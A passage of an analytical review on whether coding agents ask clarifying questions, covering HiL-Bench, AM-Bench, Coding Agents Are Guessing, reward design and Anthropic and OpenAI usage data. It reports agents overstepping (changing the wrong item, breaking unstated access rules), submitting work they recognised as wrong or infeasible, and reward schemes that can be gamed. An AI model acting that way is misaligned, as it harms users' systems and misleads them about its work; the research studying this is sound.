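Both arrangements used the same trained model, so training had not removed its ability to recognise gaps and ask useful questions, but the model did not fully use that ability while it was also writing code. This fits the argument about fully specified tasks if training on them taught the model to work silently whenever it codes. An agent whose only job is to look for gaps is in a less familiar situation, where that habit might not apply.

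Splitting the work between two agents could also help for reasons unrelated to training. A long coding session could distract any agent from what the request left out, and a second agent adds computation. Researchers could test these explanations by splitting the work the same way for a model trained on incomplete tasks. If training on fully specified tasks caused the problem, the split should help that model less. Developers can benefit from the split without knowing the cause, and can try it before paying to retrain a model or to train a separate one to ask questions.

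Prompting can have a similar effect. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents were better at seeking clarification when prompted to judge their confidence in their next action separately from their uncertainty about the request.

The 94% recovery may not carry over to other tests. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one by Edwards and Schuster, often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* instead generates many possible questions and, much like the value-of-information rule, selects those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it balanced precision and recall better than the other methods compared for all four coding agents tested.

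### Telling a sound inference from a lucky guess

A good engineer often works out a missing detail without asking. The rest of the program may show how it names things, what other functions expect and how it handles errors, and a colleague would be annoyed by a question that five minutes' reading could answer. The results partly support this objection. With nobody to ask, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 78% as many tasks in the *Ask or Assume* test as it did with complete instructions. On LHAW's benign coding tasks, the four models solved 89–100% without asking. When the Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* did ask, they first explored the code, as a good engineer would, and then asked about what they couldn't find there.

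But a correct result doesn't show that the agent had good reason for its assumption. In one shortened issue, Qwen 3 Coder had to correct how a program interpreted two-digit years in web dates. Without exploring much of the code, it recalled internet standards, assumed that the program's fixed cut-off was wrong, and wrote a solution that passed. It may have inferred this from its knowledge of the standards or seen the public fix during training.

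Running the same task several times can reveal some lucky guesses. If two values are equally plausible and the agent chooses at random each time, it succeeds at least once in three runs with probability 7/8, but in all three with probability only 1/8. LHAW's main scores require only one success in three runs, so an agent that guesses this way usually gets credit, although the benchmark's labels separate reliable success from variable results.

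*AM-Bench* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 39.9% of its incomplete tasks at least once in three runs, but only 11.0% in all three. For GLM-5.3, the figures were 36.1% and 12.3%. Most of the tasks that each model solved at least once were therefore tasks it could not solve reliably. This inconsistency comes partly from guesswork and partly from ordinary coding mistakes.

Running the same task repeatedly doesn't reveal whether an agent always makes the same assumption. If it always returns an empty list when a file is unreadable, it will pass every run for a user who wants an empty list and fail every run for a user who wants an error message. Researchers could detect this with two tests that none of these studies ran. The first would keep the request and files the same and change only what the user wants, so an agent that never asks could satisfy only one of the two users. The second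 would also change the evidence in the files to match what the user wants, to see whether the agent's choice changes with it.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, kept the files and the correct action the same and varied only the instruction. An instruction might name the exact item to delete or say "the old one" when several items fit. They used 2,208 prompts covering 69 kinds of software maintenance. A program compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the right thing, changed the wrong thing or done more than necessary. Agents changed the wrong thing or did too much in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. This design measures the harm from bad guesses, which a test of the finished code could miss. But it can't show whether an agent that deleted the right item had a reason to choose it.

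An agent can also infer the right result and still do something the user would have forbidden. When *AM-Bench* left out rules about what agents were allowed to do, such as which data they could access, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with full instructions. But every completed run broke at least one of the missing rules, so the success rate was zero. A careful engineer might have guessed some of these rules, such as leaving stored passwords alone, but would have had to ask about others. The agents seldom asked, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the agents' questions would have raised the success rate to only 3.2%.

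## Agents that discover missing information midway

In the coding tests above, researchers mostly removed details from the request, so a careful reader could often spot the gap before starting work. On a real job, some gaps appear only after work begins. A request to filter a table by "overall" rating looks complete until somebody opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to test whether agents notice such gaps as they work and ask about them.

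The benchmark has 150 coding tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks adapted from BIRD, an older test of turning English questions into SQL database queries. Experts in each field put three to five gaps in every task, 1,131 in all, by editing the instructions and often the code, the database or its documentation. Each edited task had to read like a real work request, without obvious placeholders such as "TODO".

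### Three kinds of gap

About 42% of the gaps are missing information, meaning a value that the agent needs and cannot find anywhere. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, which allow several readings that lead to different results. For example, a question about countries in the Middle East is ambiguous because users differ over which countries to include. The remaining 22% are contradictions. One task asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

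To check that the gaps surface during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and someone to ask, but no access to the databases or their documentation. Its gap recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, since both halves of a contradiction often appear in the request. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of what it needed, at least on the database tasks. The paper reports no such check for coding.

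### Making guesses fail

A lucky guess earns full marks on SWE-bench, so HiL-Bench is designed to make guessing useless. The answer to each gap must be one exact value or behaviour that is hard to guess and appears only in a list held by the simulated user. A precise colour code or a timeout in milliseconds qualifies, but the number of times a program should retry a failed connection doesn't, because an experienced developer would say three and often be right. For the coding tasks, HiL-Bench also compresses the project's edit history so that agents can't look up the answer there.

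Every task then had to pass two automated checks. The reference models had to solve it no more than 5% of the time when they had nobody to ask, and at least one of them had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. Passing both checks shows that the gaps were the main obstacle.

The 5% limit is less strict than it looks, because an agent must fill every gap correctly to pass. A task with four gaps could meet the limit even if an agent guessed each one correctly 47% of the time, since the agent would then pass on only 0.47⁴, or about 5%, of its attempts. Human reviewers had to catch gaps that were this easy to guess, and each task went through five or six rounds of review.

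These rules exclude details that an agent could reasonably infer, so they also exclude many cases where a good engineer would be right not to ask. This makes the benchmark better at detecting silent guesses than at rewarding sound inferences, though needless questions do lower an agent's score for asking.

### The simulated user

Agents reach the user through a tool called ask_human. The system prompt instructs the agent to ask a knowledgeable person, described as available, when it can't resolve something from the files, so asking doesn't depend on the agent's own initiative. The tool uses the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

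This makes the scoring repeatable, but the tool rejects questions it classifies as too broad and addresses at most one gap per question. An agent that puts three good questions into one message therefore gets one answer, whereas a person would normally answer all three.

The tool also makes mistakes. It recognised 91% of the valid questions in a human-labelled test. If its errors were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 0.91⁴, or 69%, of the time. Otherwise it would have to rephrase a question that had just been rejected as irrelevant. The main results count the best of three runs, which makes up for most of this, but each wrong rejection still makes the agent's questions look less precise than they were.

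### Ask-F1

The benchmark combines question precision P and gap recall R in a score called Ask-F1, their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays near the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each recover a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

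When every successful question recovers a different gap, the formula becomes simpler. With n questions, m of them successful, and k gaps, precision is m/n and recall is m/k, which gives

Ask-F1 = 2m/(n + k).

The example comes to 8/55, again 14.5%. This version also shows that one more question raises the expected score when its probability h of recovering a new gap exceeds m/(n + k), half the current score. An agent at 14.5% gains from any question with more than about a 7% chance of success, while an agent at 80% needs more than a 40% chance. Under Ask-F1, the threshold is therefore lowest for an agent that has already asked dozens of bad questions, when a real user would be losing patience.

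Ask-F1 also gives every gap the same weight, whatever the stakes. It is undefined for a complete task, because k is zero and recall is therefore zero divided by zero. An agent could pester users with questions on every complete task without changing its Ask-F1.

### Results for four models

The table gives the results for four models from the paper. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs passes.

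| Tasks and model | Solved, full information | Solved, with ask_human | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Databases: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
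| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Coding: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Coding: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task but needed roughly four answers, so it had little chance of solving many of them. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, recovered three in five of the missing details, but its database score still fell by 51 points.

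Much of that fall comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every gap. If Claude recovered each gap independently with probability 0.612, it would recover all four in a single run 14% of the time, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time. It actually solved 39.3% of the tasks. *HiL-Bench* calls the difference between the two conditions a "judgment gap", but its size depends heavily on how many gaps the designers put into each task. With one gap per task, the same recall would have given Claude a far higher score. Gap recall is therefore a better guide than the share of tasks solved to how often these agents missed something.

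Comparing the two kinds of task also helps test whether practice at coding makes models ask fewer questions. In LHAW, all four models asked least often on coding tasks, but the missing details there were also easier to infer. HiL-Bench excludes easily inferred details from both its coding and its database tasks, and most of the difference disappears. Claude and the two GPT models asked slightly more questions per task when coding than when querying databases, although the coding tasks had fewer missing details. Only Gemini asked far fewer questions when coding.

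Claude asked about as many questions in both domains, but their precision fell from 54% to 26%. The researchers suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary software practice that they fill gaps in code with common patterns, whereas a database's private definitions are easier to recognise as unknown. This would explain why an agent overlooks a gap in code, even if it hasn't learned any reluctance to ask. Training on complete coding tasks could still contribute, because it rewards predicting what programmers conventionally want.

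### How the agents failed

The researchers had another language model sort more than 3,600 records of failed runs into failures of tool use, of logic and of "alignment", which here means pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. The model gave nearly the same labels when run twice, which shows consistency. Spot checks turned up no systematic disagreement with the labels, but the paper gives no figure for how often people agreed with them.

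The GPT models usually went wrong at the start. When GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship" badges in one database, it ignored that word and searched for any badge. In another task, it matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" in the request to a column called economic_resilience, even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the live database. Giving these models someone to ask made little difference to how they failed, because they seldom detected anything that needed clarification.

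Gemini often stalled on database tasks when it had nobody to ask. The paper reports that access to the user changed its tool-use failures from mostly unfinished work to mostly wrong actions, and concludes that asking prompted it to act, usually incorrectly. The percentages support this, but the counts behind them are kinder to Gemini. Unfinished runs fell from 28 to 3, and wrong actions also fell, from 19 to 14. Wrong actions became a larger share of the failures because the stalls had almost vanished. (Some of its failures may have moved elsewhere, since its alignment failures rose from 22 to 35.)

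The most quoted finding comes from a summary that Elfeki and colleagues wrote for Scale's website. They write that in 45% of its alignment failures, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure represents nine of 20 database failures. Claude had no ask_human tool in those runs, so it could have declared the task impossible and stopped, but it couldn't have consulted anyone.

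When Claude did have the tool, it submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong in 8 of 20 cases. The shares were similar for the other models with the tool, at 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 of 35 for Gemini and 6 of 21 for GPT-5.4. Claude differed mainly in that it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was infeasible. The researchers saw this only on database tasks, and in none of the other three models. Some of the reasoning models in the mathematics experiments behaved in much the same way.

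These cases matter for training because an agent that overlooks missing information needs a different remedy from one that notices the gap and carries on. But there are too few of them to show which problem is more common in Claude. Claude had 97 logic failures on the same tasks, and most of those involved wrong beliefs, poor planning or unfinished work.

The paper concludes that each family's pattern of failure was "baked in by training". The resemblance between the two GPT models supports this, but the researchers did not compare any of the four models before and after a stage of training. Instructions also have a large effect. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) raised the share of these tasks that OpenAI's Codex solved from 7% to 53% by telling it more forcefully to ask.

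### Newer models

The claim in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that no leading model comes close to the performance it reaches with full information is out of date. On the benchmark's current leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores highest, at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex 4.3%. The margins of error are about three to six points.

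The scores appear to combine both domains and count the best of three runs, as in the paper. By that measure, the four models in the table above averaged 77–87% with full information, so the best new models solve about as many tasks by asking as those models did with everything supplied. The new models would probably score higher with full information, so asking may still not fully make up for what is missing.

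Some older models also score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 35%, while GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at 4%. Scale doesn't explain the changes, so it is safer to compare leaderboard scores with each other than with the paper's results. Progress on the leaderboard has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3%, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7%, though their margins of error overlap.

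InteractComp found that models improved little at asking questions over 15 months, though they improved greatly at search. On HiL-Bench, however, the latest models are clearly much better at obtaining missing information than those of early 2026. It isn't clear from the scores why. Developers may have added incomplete tasks to their training, or general improvements may have helped agents notice what a file doesn't contain. Two thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public, so some developers may also have trained their models on them or on close copies.

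The rankings also don't show how many questions the new models needed. They count solved tasks and ignore the user's time, so a model could rank high whether it asked five questions per task or fifty. Models that solve almost the same share of tasks can also differ considerably in how well they ask. In the paper's last table, which reports both measures for two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% with an Ask-F1 of 42%.

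### Training a model to ask

The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. They ran one experiment on databases and another on coding, each with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out test tasks. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

Ask-F1 would have made a poor reward because the model would have received a single number after a long run, with little indication of which questions had helped. Each question was therefore scored as the model asked it. A question that targeted a gap in the task added 0.3 to the reward, and one that was irrelevant or repeated an answered question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the run, the model also received a reward from 0 to 1, equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

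If a question has a probability h of hitting a new gap, the expected reward for asking it is

0.3h − 0.1(1 − h) = 0.4h − 0.1.

This is positive when h is greater than 0.25, so a question pays if it has better than a one-in-four chance of success. The reward at the end lowers that threshold. In a task with four gaps, each new one adds another 0.25, and a question is worth asking when

0.55h − 0.1(1 − h) > 0,

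which means when h exceeds about 15%. The penalty is still large enough to discourage indiscriminate asking. The agent in the Ask-F1 example, with 4 hits and 46 misses on a task with five gaps, would earn 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8, or −2.6. Saying nothing would have earned 0.

The reward does not depend on solving the task, so a model that asked about every gap and then wrote nonsense would receive the full reward. The gains in solved tasks are therefore more interesting than the gains in Ask-F1, which the reward encouraged almost directly. The table gives the results on the held-out tasks, taken from Scale's own copy of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

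| Domain | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on databases and 17 on coding. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, and the agent solved about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks, so the coding gain could easily be luck. The Ask-F1 gains rest on more evidence because each task is missing several pieces of information.

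It took only 120 tasks to produce these gains, which fits the idea that models ask too rarely for ordinary training to affect how they ask. But a model that had learned from complete tasks to avoid questions might improve just as quickly. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness can be corrected, but not what caused it.

### Was it a general skill?

The researchers also tested each trained model on the domain it wasn't trained on. Training on coding seems to have raised Ask-F1 on databases from 18% to about 30%, and training on databases raised it on coding from 4% to about 12%. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve and to act on it, rather than learning heuristics specific to either domain.

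The paper's own figures are evidence against the first half of this claim. Training on the other domain improved performance by 12 points on database tasks and 8 on coding tasks, compared with 28 and 17 from training on the same domain. If the model had learned only a general skill, training on the other domain should have worked about as well as training on the same one. Slightly more than half of the improvement seems to have depended on practice with the same kind of task, although the proportion is uncertain because there were so few test tasks.

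The part that did carry over could also be narrower than a sense of when to ask. Both domains used the same harness, tool and judge. A model that had seldom used ask_human could have learned that the tool exists and that using it is rewarded. It could also have learned what sort of question the judge accepts, namely a specific one about a single detail. These lessons would improve both recall and precision in either domain, but they might be of little use with a person, who can answer a broad question or several at once.

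A more serious problem is that every training task contained at least three gaps, so the model had no opportunity to learn that some tasks require no questions. A policy of always asking about the four most doubtful details would have worked well throughout training. It would also have scored well on the held-out tasks, which had just as many gaps, but it would produce four needless questions on a complete task.

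The penalty of 0.1 gives some protection, because it teaches the model to tell real gaps from other details within a task. But how often a suspicious detail is a real gap depends on how common gaps are. Suppose each task involves 20 details that an agent might ask about, and four of them are gaps. An agent that asks about 80% of the gaps and 10% of the other details will ask 4.8 questions on average, 3.2 of them about gaps. Its precision is 67% and its Ask-F1 is 73%, better than any model in the paper.

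If the same agent does ordinary work in which only one task in ten has gaps, it asks two needless questions on each complete task (10% of the 20 details). Over ten tasks, it asks about 23 questions and still gets only 3.2 hits. Its precision drops to 14%, well below the 25% at which asking breaks even on reward, although its ability to tell a gap from an ordinary detail hasn't changed.

The paper reports no test of the trained model on complete tasks, and it doesn't count the other models' needless questions on such tasks either. Such a test would have taken little extra work, because the researchers already had versions of the tasks with every answer supplied. They could have left the ask_human tool switched on and counted the questions. *Ambig-SWE* made much the same comparison with complete and shortened issues.

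Other training results suggest that a model trained only on incomplete tasks may do worse on complete ones. When half the problems in the mathematics experiments were unanswerable, two of the models became much less accurate on the rest, and here every training task was incomplete. Beam's training with simulated users also produced needless questions. Qwen3 32B may have avoided this. Its final Ask-F1 of 46% on databases and 21% on coding suggests that its asking was still imperfect, and a model that misses many gaps may also stay quiet on complete tasks. Without the counts, either outcome is possible.

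Adding complete tasks to the training would not have required a new reward. The final reward is zero when the model finds no gap, and each irrelevant question subtracts 0.1, so on a complete task a silent model would earn 0 and any question would lower its score. Training would then encourage the model to learn whether a task has gaps as well as where they are. Other researchers have designed rewards that address needless questions more directly, but even this one could have been used to test whether the model had learned when not to ask questions.

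## How often coding products ask in real use

The low rates of asking described so far come from tests in which researchers removed details on purpose. Records of ordinary work contain the strongest evidence against the idea that agents never consult their users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026, sorted by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

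These findings are separate, and the factor of two applies only to the first, which compares Claude with itself on different tasks. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* combines them and reports that Claude stops for clarification twice as often as humans interrupt it. Suppose Claude asked on 6% of the simplest tasks and 13% of the most complex, while users interrupted it on 5% and 6%. Claude's rate would have more than doubled, but on the simplest tasks it would have asked only 1.2 times as often as users interrupted it.

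Neither comparison shows the absolute rate at which Claude asks questions. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude), and experienced users about 9%. Claude could ask somewhat more often than users interrupted and still finish most turns without a question.

Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But task length alone could produce a similar rise. If Claude had a 1% chance of asking at every step, however clear the task, it would ask at least once in 4.9% of five-step tasks and 11.4% of twelve-step tasks. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare clear and unclear tasks of the same length.

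The company warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. In Plan Mode, Claude shows the user a plan to edit and approve before it starts. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the sessions themselves.

### Why Claude stopped

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for its stops. The five most common were these.

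| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason plainly involves a clarifying question about an underspecified task. Asking the user to choose between approaches may also be clarifying, if the user has a preference that isn't clear from the files, but Claude may instead be handing over a decision it could have made itself. A request for a password doesn't show whether an agent prefers asking to guessing, because the agent can't guess the password.

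The percentages are also shares of stops, not tasks. If Claude stopped for one of these reasons in 10% of turns, it would stop to clarify a vague request in 1.3% of turns.

Claude also classified the reasons users gave for interrupting. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Some of these users were probably filling gaps that Claude had not asked about, though the category also covers ordinary mistakes. Another 5% changed their requirements midway, which an earlier question might not have prevented.

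Claude Code is a poor test of the effect of training on fully specified tasks alone, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In a later post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended character, also favours seeking clarification over acting on assumptions.

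The post presents the doubling of Claude's questions on complex tasks as a sign of what this training does. That is plausible, but neither publication compares Claude with a version that lacked the training. The records therefore show that "never" is wrong, but not whether training on fully specified tasks makes models ask less. A model could ask often because its developers offset the effect of those tasks, or because the tasks had little effect.

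### Many questions, many missed gaps

Coding agents can ask questions often in real use and still have low gap recall in tests, because the two measures have different denominators. Anthropic counted Claude's questions but had no list of the details each user had left out. Suppose 1,000 tasks have 400 missing details in total. Claude asks 150 questions, 60 of which each recover a different missing detail, and users interrupt 100 times. Claude has asked 1.5 times as often as users interrupted, but its gap recall is 60/400, or 15%.

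On HiL-Bench's coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 likewise averaged 4.7 questions and still missed about two thirds of the gaps.

The tasks also differ, because HiL-Bench excludes details that an agent could reasonably guess, whereas programmers using Claude Code presumably leave out many that it can infer from the code. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so programmers often see a bad guess quickly and can easily correct it in their next message. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, were irreversible.

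When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The figures don't show whether Claude was asking better questions, making better guesses or writing better code.

### Harnesses that discourage questions

A rival explanation is that the models may ask less because the software around them doesn't let them ask more. In Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh and colleagues tested this by running HiL-Bench tasks in four harnesses that programmers use: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open harness OpenCode with GLM 5.1. The first three have a built-in tool for asking the user. OpenCode had none, so the researchers added one.

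With the default instructions, all four agents asked few questions. Claude Code solved 3% of the tasks and Codex 7%, again counting the best of three attempts. Trinh and colleagues attribute the lack of questions partly to the harnesses, which sometimes strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, so an agent that discovered a gap midway had no good way to raise it. But GLM 5.1 also asked few questions in OpenCode, where the researchers had supplied the tool.

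For a rough comparison, the original HiL-Bench paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 29% in SWE-agent, a research harness whose prompt encouraged questions. The two sets of runs may not have covered exactly the same tasks, but gaps of more than 20 points are hard to explain without differences in the harness and its instructions. GPT-5.5 also changed its order of work, asking questions early in SWE-agent but exploring the code first in Codex.

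To get the agents to ask, the researchers then added written guidance on when and how to do so, reinforced it in the system prompt, and gave every agent the benchmark's own question tool. The agents used this tool much more effectively than the built-in ones.

Different wordings helped different agents. When Codex was commanded to ask and told it would otherwise fail, its average rose from 0.5 questions to 4.7, and its success rate reached the 53% mentioned earlier. The same wording added only 0.9 questions to Claude Code's average and brought its success rate to 12%.

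Claude Code responded better to a narrower change. The basic guidance let agents skip a question if they could resolve it from the code. Trinh and colleagues replaced this with a rule that even implicit answers in the code were not good enough, which raised Claude Code's success rate by 22%. This is apparently a relative increase, which would be only a few percentage points. Codex did not improve with this change. Claude Code's best success rate under any instructions was 15%.

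Codex's jump is good evidence that its silence was not a fixed property of GPT-5.5, since the model could find the gaps and ask about them when pushed. Claude Code's small gains fit the harness explanation less well, unless another part of its default set-up still discouraged Claude from asking. Because every harness ran a different model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

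The test was also easy for the successful instructions, because every HiL-Bench task is missing information. In ordinary work, forbidding an agent to infer anything from the code would soon irritate most programmers.

### The same model in two harnesses

*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the July 2026 study of software maintenance instructions, comes closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the harness. Ji and colleagues ran two models both in OpenCode and in the harness made by each model's developer. A third model, DeepSeek-v4, ran only in OpenCode. All the agents had permission to act without confirmation.

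In the table, an agent "acted safely" if it did what the user intended and nothing more. It "overstepped" if it changed the wrong thing or did too much. Agents that stopped without asking either refused or ended with an analysis, a plan or a trial run. Rows add up to less than 100% because some runs fit none of these categories.

| Model and harness | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked | Stopped without asking |
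|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Its training was the same in both, so the harness must account for the difference. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, switching harnesses changed the rate of asking by only six percentage points. Within OpenCode, Haiku asked more than 20 times as often as DeepSeek-v4. Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask belongs mainly to the model, and that the harness affects whether that tendency appears.

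Both models asked more often in their own developer's product than in OpenCode, which also counts against the idea that commercial harnesses generally suppress questions. Codex and Claude Code seemed to suppress them in Scale's test, but that test compared them with a research prompt that encouraged questions, so the apparent effect of a product depends partly on what it is compared with.

The extra questions did not obviously prevent harm. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, while the share of runs in which it acted safely was ten percentage points lower in Codex. On balance, the extra questions replaced correct actions and silent stops, and hardly reduced bad guesses. Asking a question also ended the run in this test, so the agents never got to use an answer. If someone had replied, some of those runs would presumably have ended well.

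The agents mostly asked when an instruction could refer to several objects, which makes it clear what to ask. Vagueness about the action had a less consistent effect. As instructions became less explicit about what to do, the rate at which Haiku in Claude Code asked rose from 30% to 34% to 63%, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level.

The stakes made little difference to how often agents asked. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 42% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 47% when it would affect shared systems and be impossible to undo. Under the decision rule, an agent that is equally unsure in both cases should ask much more readily in the second. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents don't ask about a dangerous instruction because no fact is obviously missing from it.

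They suspect that the model asks more questions in Codex because Codex gives it an explicit tool for asking, but they did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode. The difference could also come from the wording of the system prompt or from any training OpenAI gave the model inside its own harness.

Two accounts from Anthropic suggest that agents need more than a tool to consult their users. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to give long-running agents a tool for sending messages to the user, but warns that the model rarely calls it unless the system prompt explains when to. In the talk *Field Guide to Fable*, Shihipar (2026), who developed Claude Code's question tool, recalls that Claude Opus 4 could barely use the tool, even after much adjustment, while Opus 4.5 could interview him with 40 questions about a specification. This is one developer's recollection, and the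 tool changed along with the models, but it suggests that newer training made the same product better at asking.

### What developers tell their agents

Developers' guides show that companies deliberately adjust how often their agents ask questions. For long jobs, Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5 to pause only before a destructive or irreversible action, when the scope of the work really changes, or when it needs something that only the user can provide. This is close to the decision rule, since the agent asks only when the stakes are high or when it can't find the information elsewhere.

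The guide offers a much stricter instruction for unattended jobs. This instruction tells the model that the user is not watching and can't answer, that a question will block the work, and that it should carry out reversible actions without asking. The model may end its turn early only if it is blocked on input that only the user can provide.

That instruction is sensible when nobody is there to reply. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of the actions taken through its programming interface and considers this an upper limit, so at least a quarter of the actions may have had nobody available to answer questions. But an agent with a plausible guess is seldom blocked. For example, an agent that had to remove "inactive customers" overnight could choose a definition of "inactive" and carry on, at least if it had a backup of the list. It would be following the instruction, but the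 user wouldn't be told about the guess unless the agent mentioned it in its final message.

Planning modes move questions to the start of the job. According to Anthropic, Plan Mode spares users from approving dozens of actions one by one, a process in which they tend to stop reading what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. These prompts are a weak substitute for clarifying questions because they show what the agent is about to do but may not reveal what it assumed. A plan can reveal assumptions, but only those the agent knows about when it writes the plan. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, most gaps surfaced only after the work had begun.

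Users can also ask an agent to question them. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) warns that when Claude Code meets something the instructions don't cover, it has to act on its best guess of what the user wants. The guide recommends having Claude interview the user before starting, one question at a time, beginning with questions whose answers would change the design. Some of the questions in Anthropic's usage records may have come from such requests, and those would reveal little about what Claude does unprompted.

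OpenAI's advice for its autumn 2026 models is mainly about keeping them from asking too many questions. Its guide *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. The guide warns that Astra may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue, and it supplies instructions to counter this, including one to "bias towards action".

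Another of these instructions tells Astra to do all the work it already has permission for before asking anything, so that the user has something concrete to approve. This makes approval easier, but it delays questions whose answers would change the work. If Astra has misunderstood the goal, it may spend an hour preparing the wrong thing.

According to the guide, Astra is also sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and unclear or conflicting guidance there can make it pause. A company could therefore change how often its agent asks by editing a file in the project, without changing the model or the system prompt.

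OpenAI says that Astra, in Codex, can ask the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate and waits where the decision is consequential. If the agent uses its best guess when the user doesn't reply in time, the question's value in the decision rule becomes r(1 − p), where r is the probability of a timely reply and p is the probability that the guess is right. With a 70% chance of guessing right and a 50% chance of a reply, that is 0.15. More questions become worthwhile because the agent loses no time waiting and asking takes only the user's attention.

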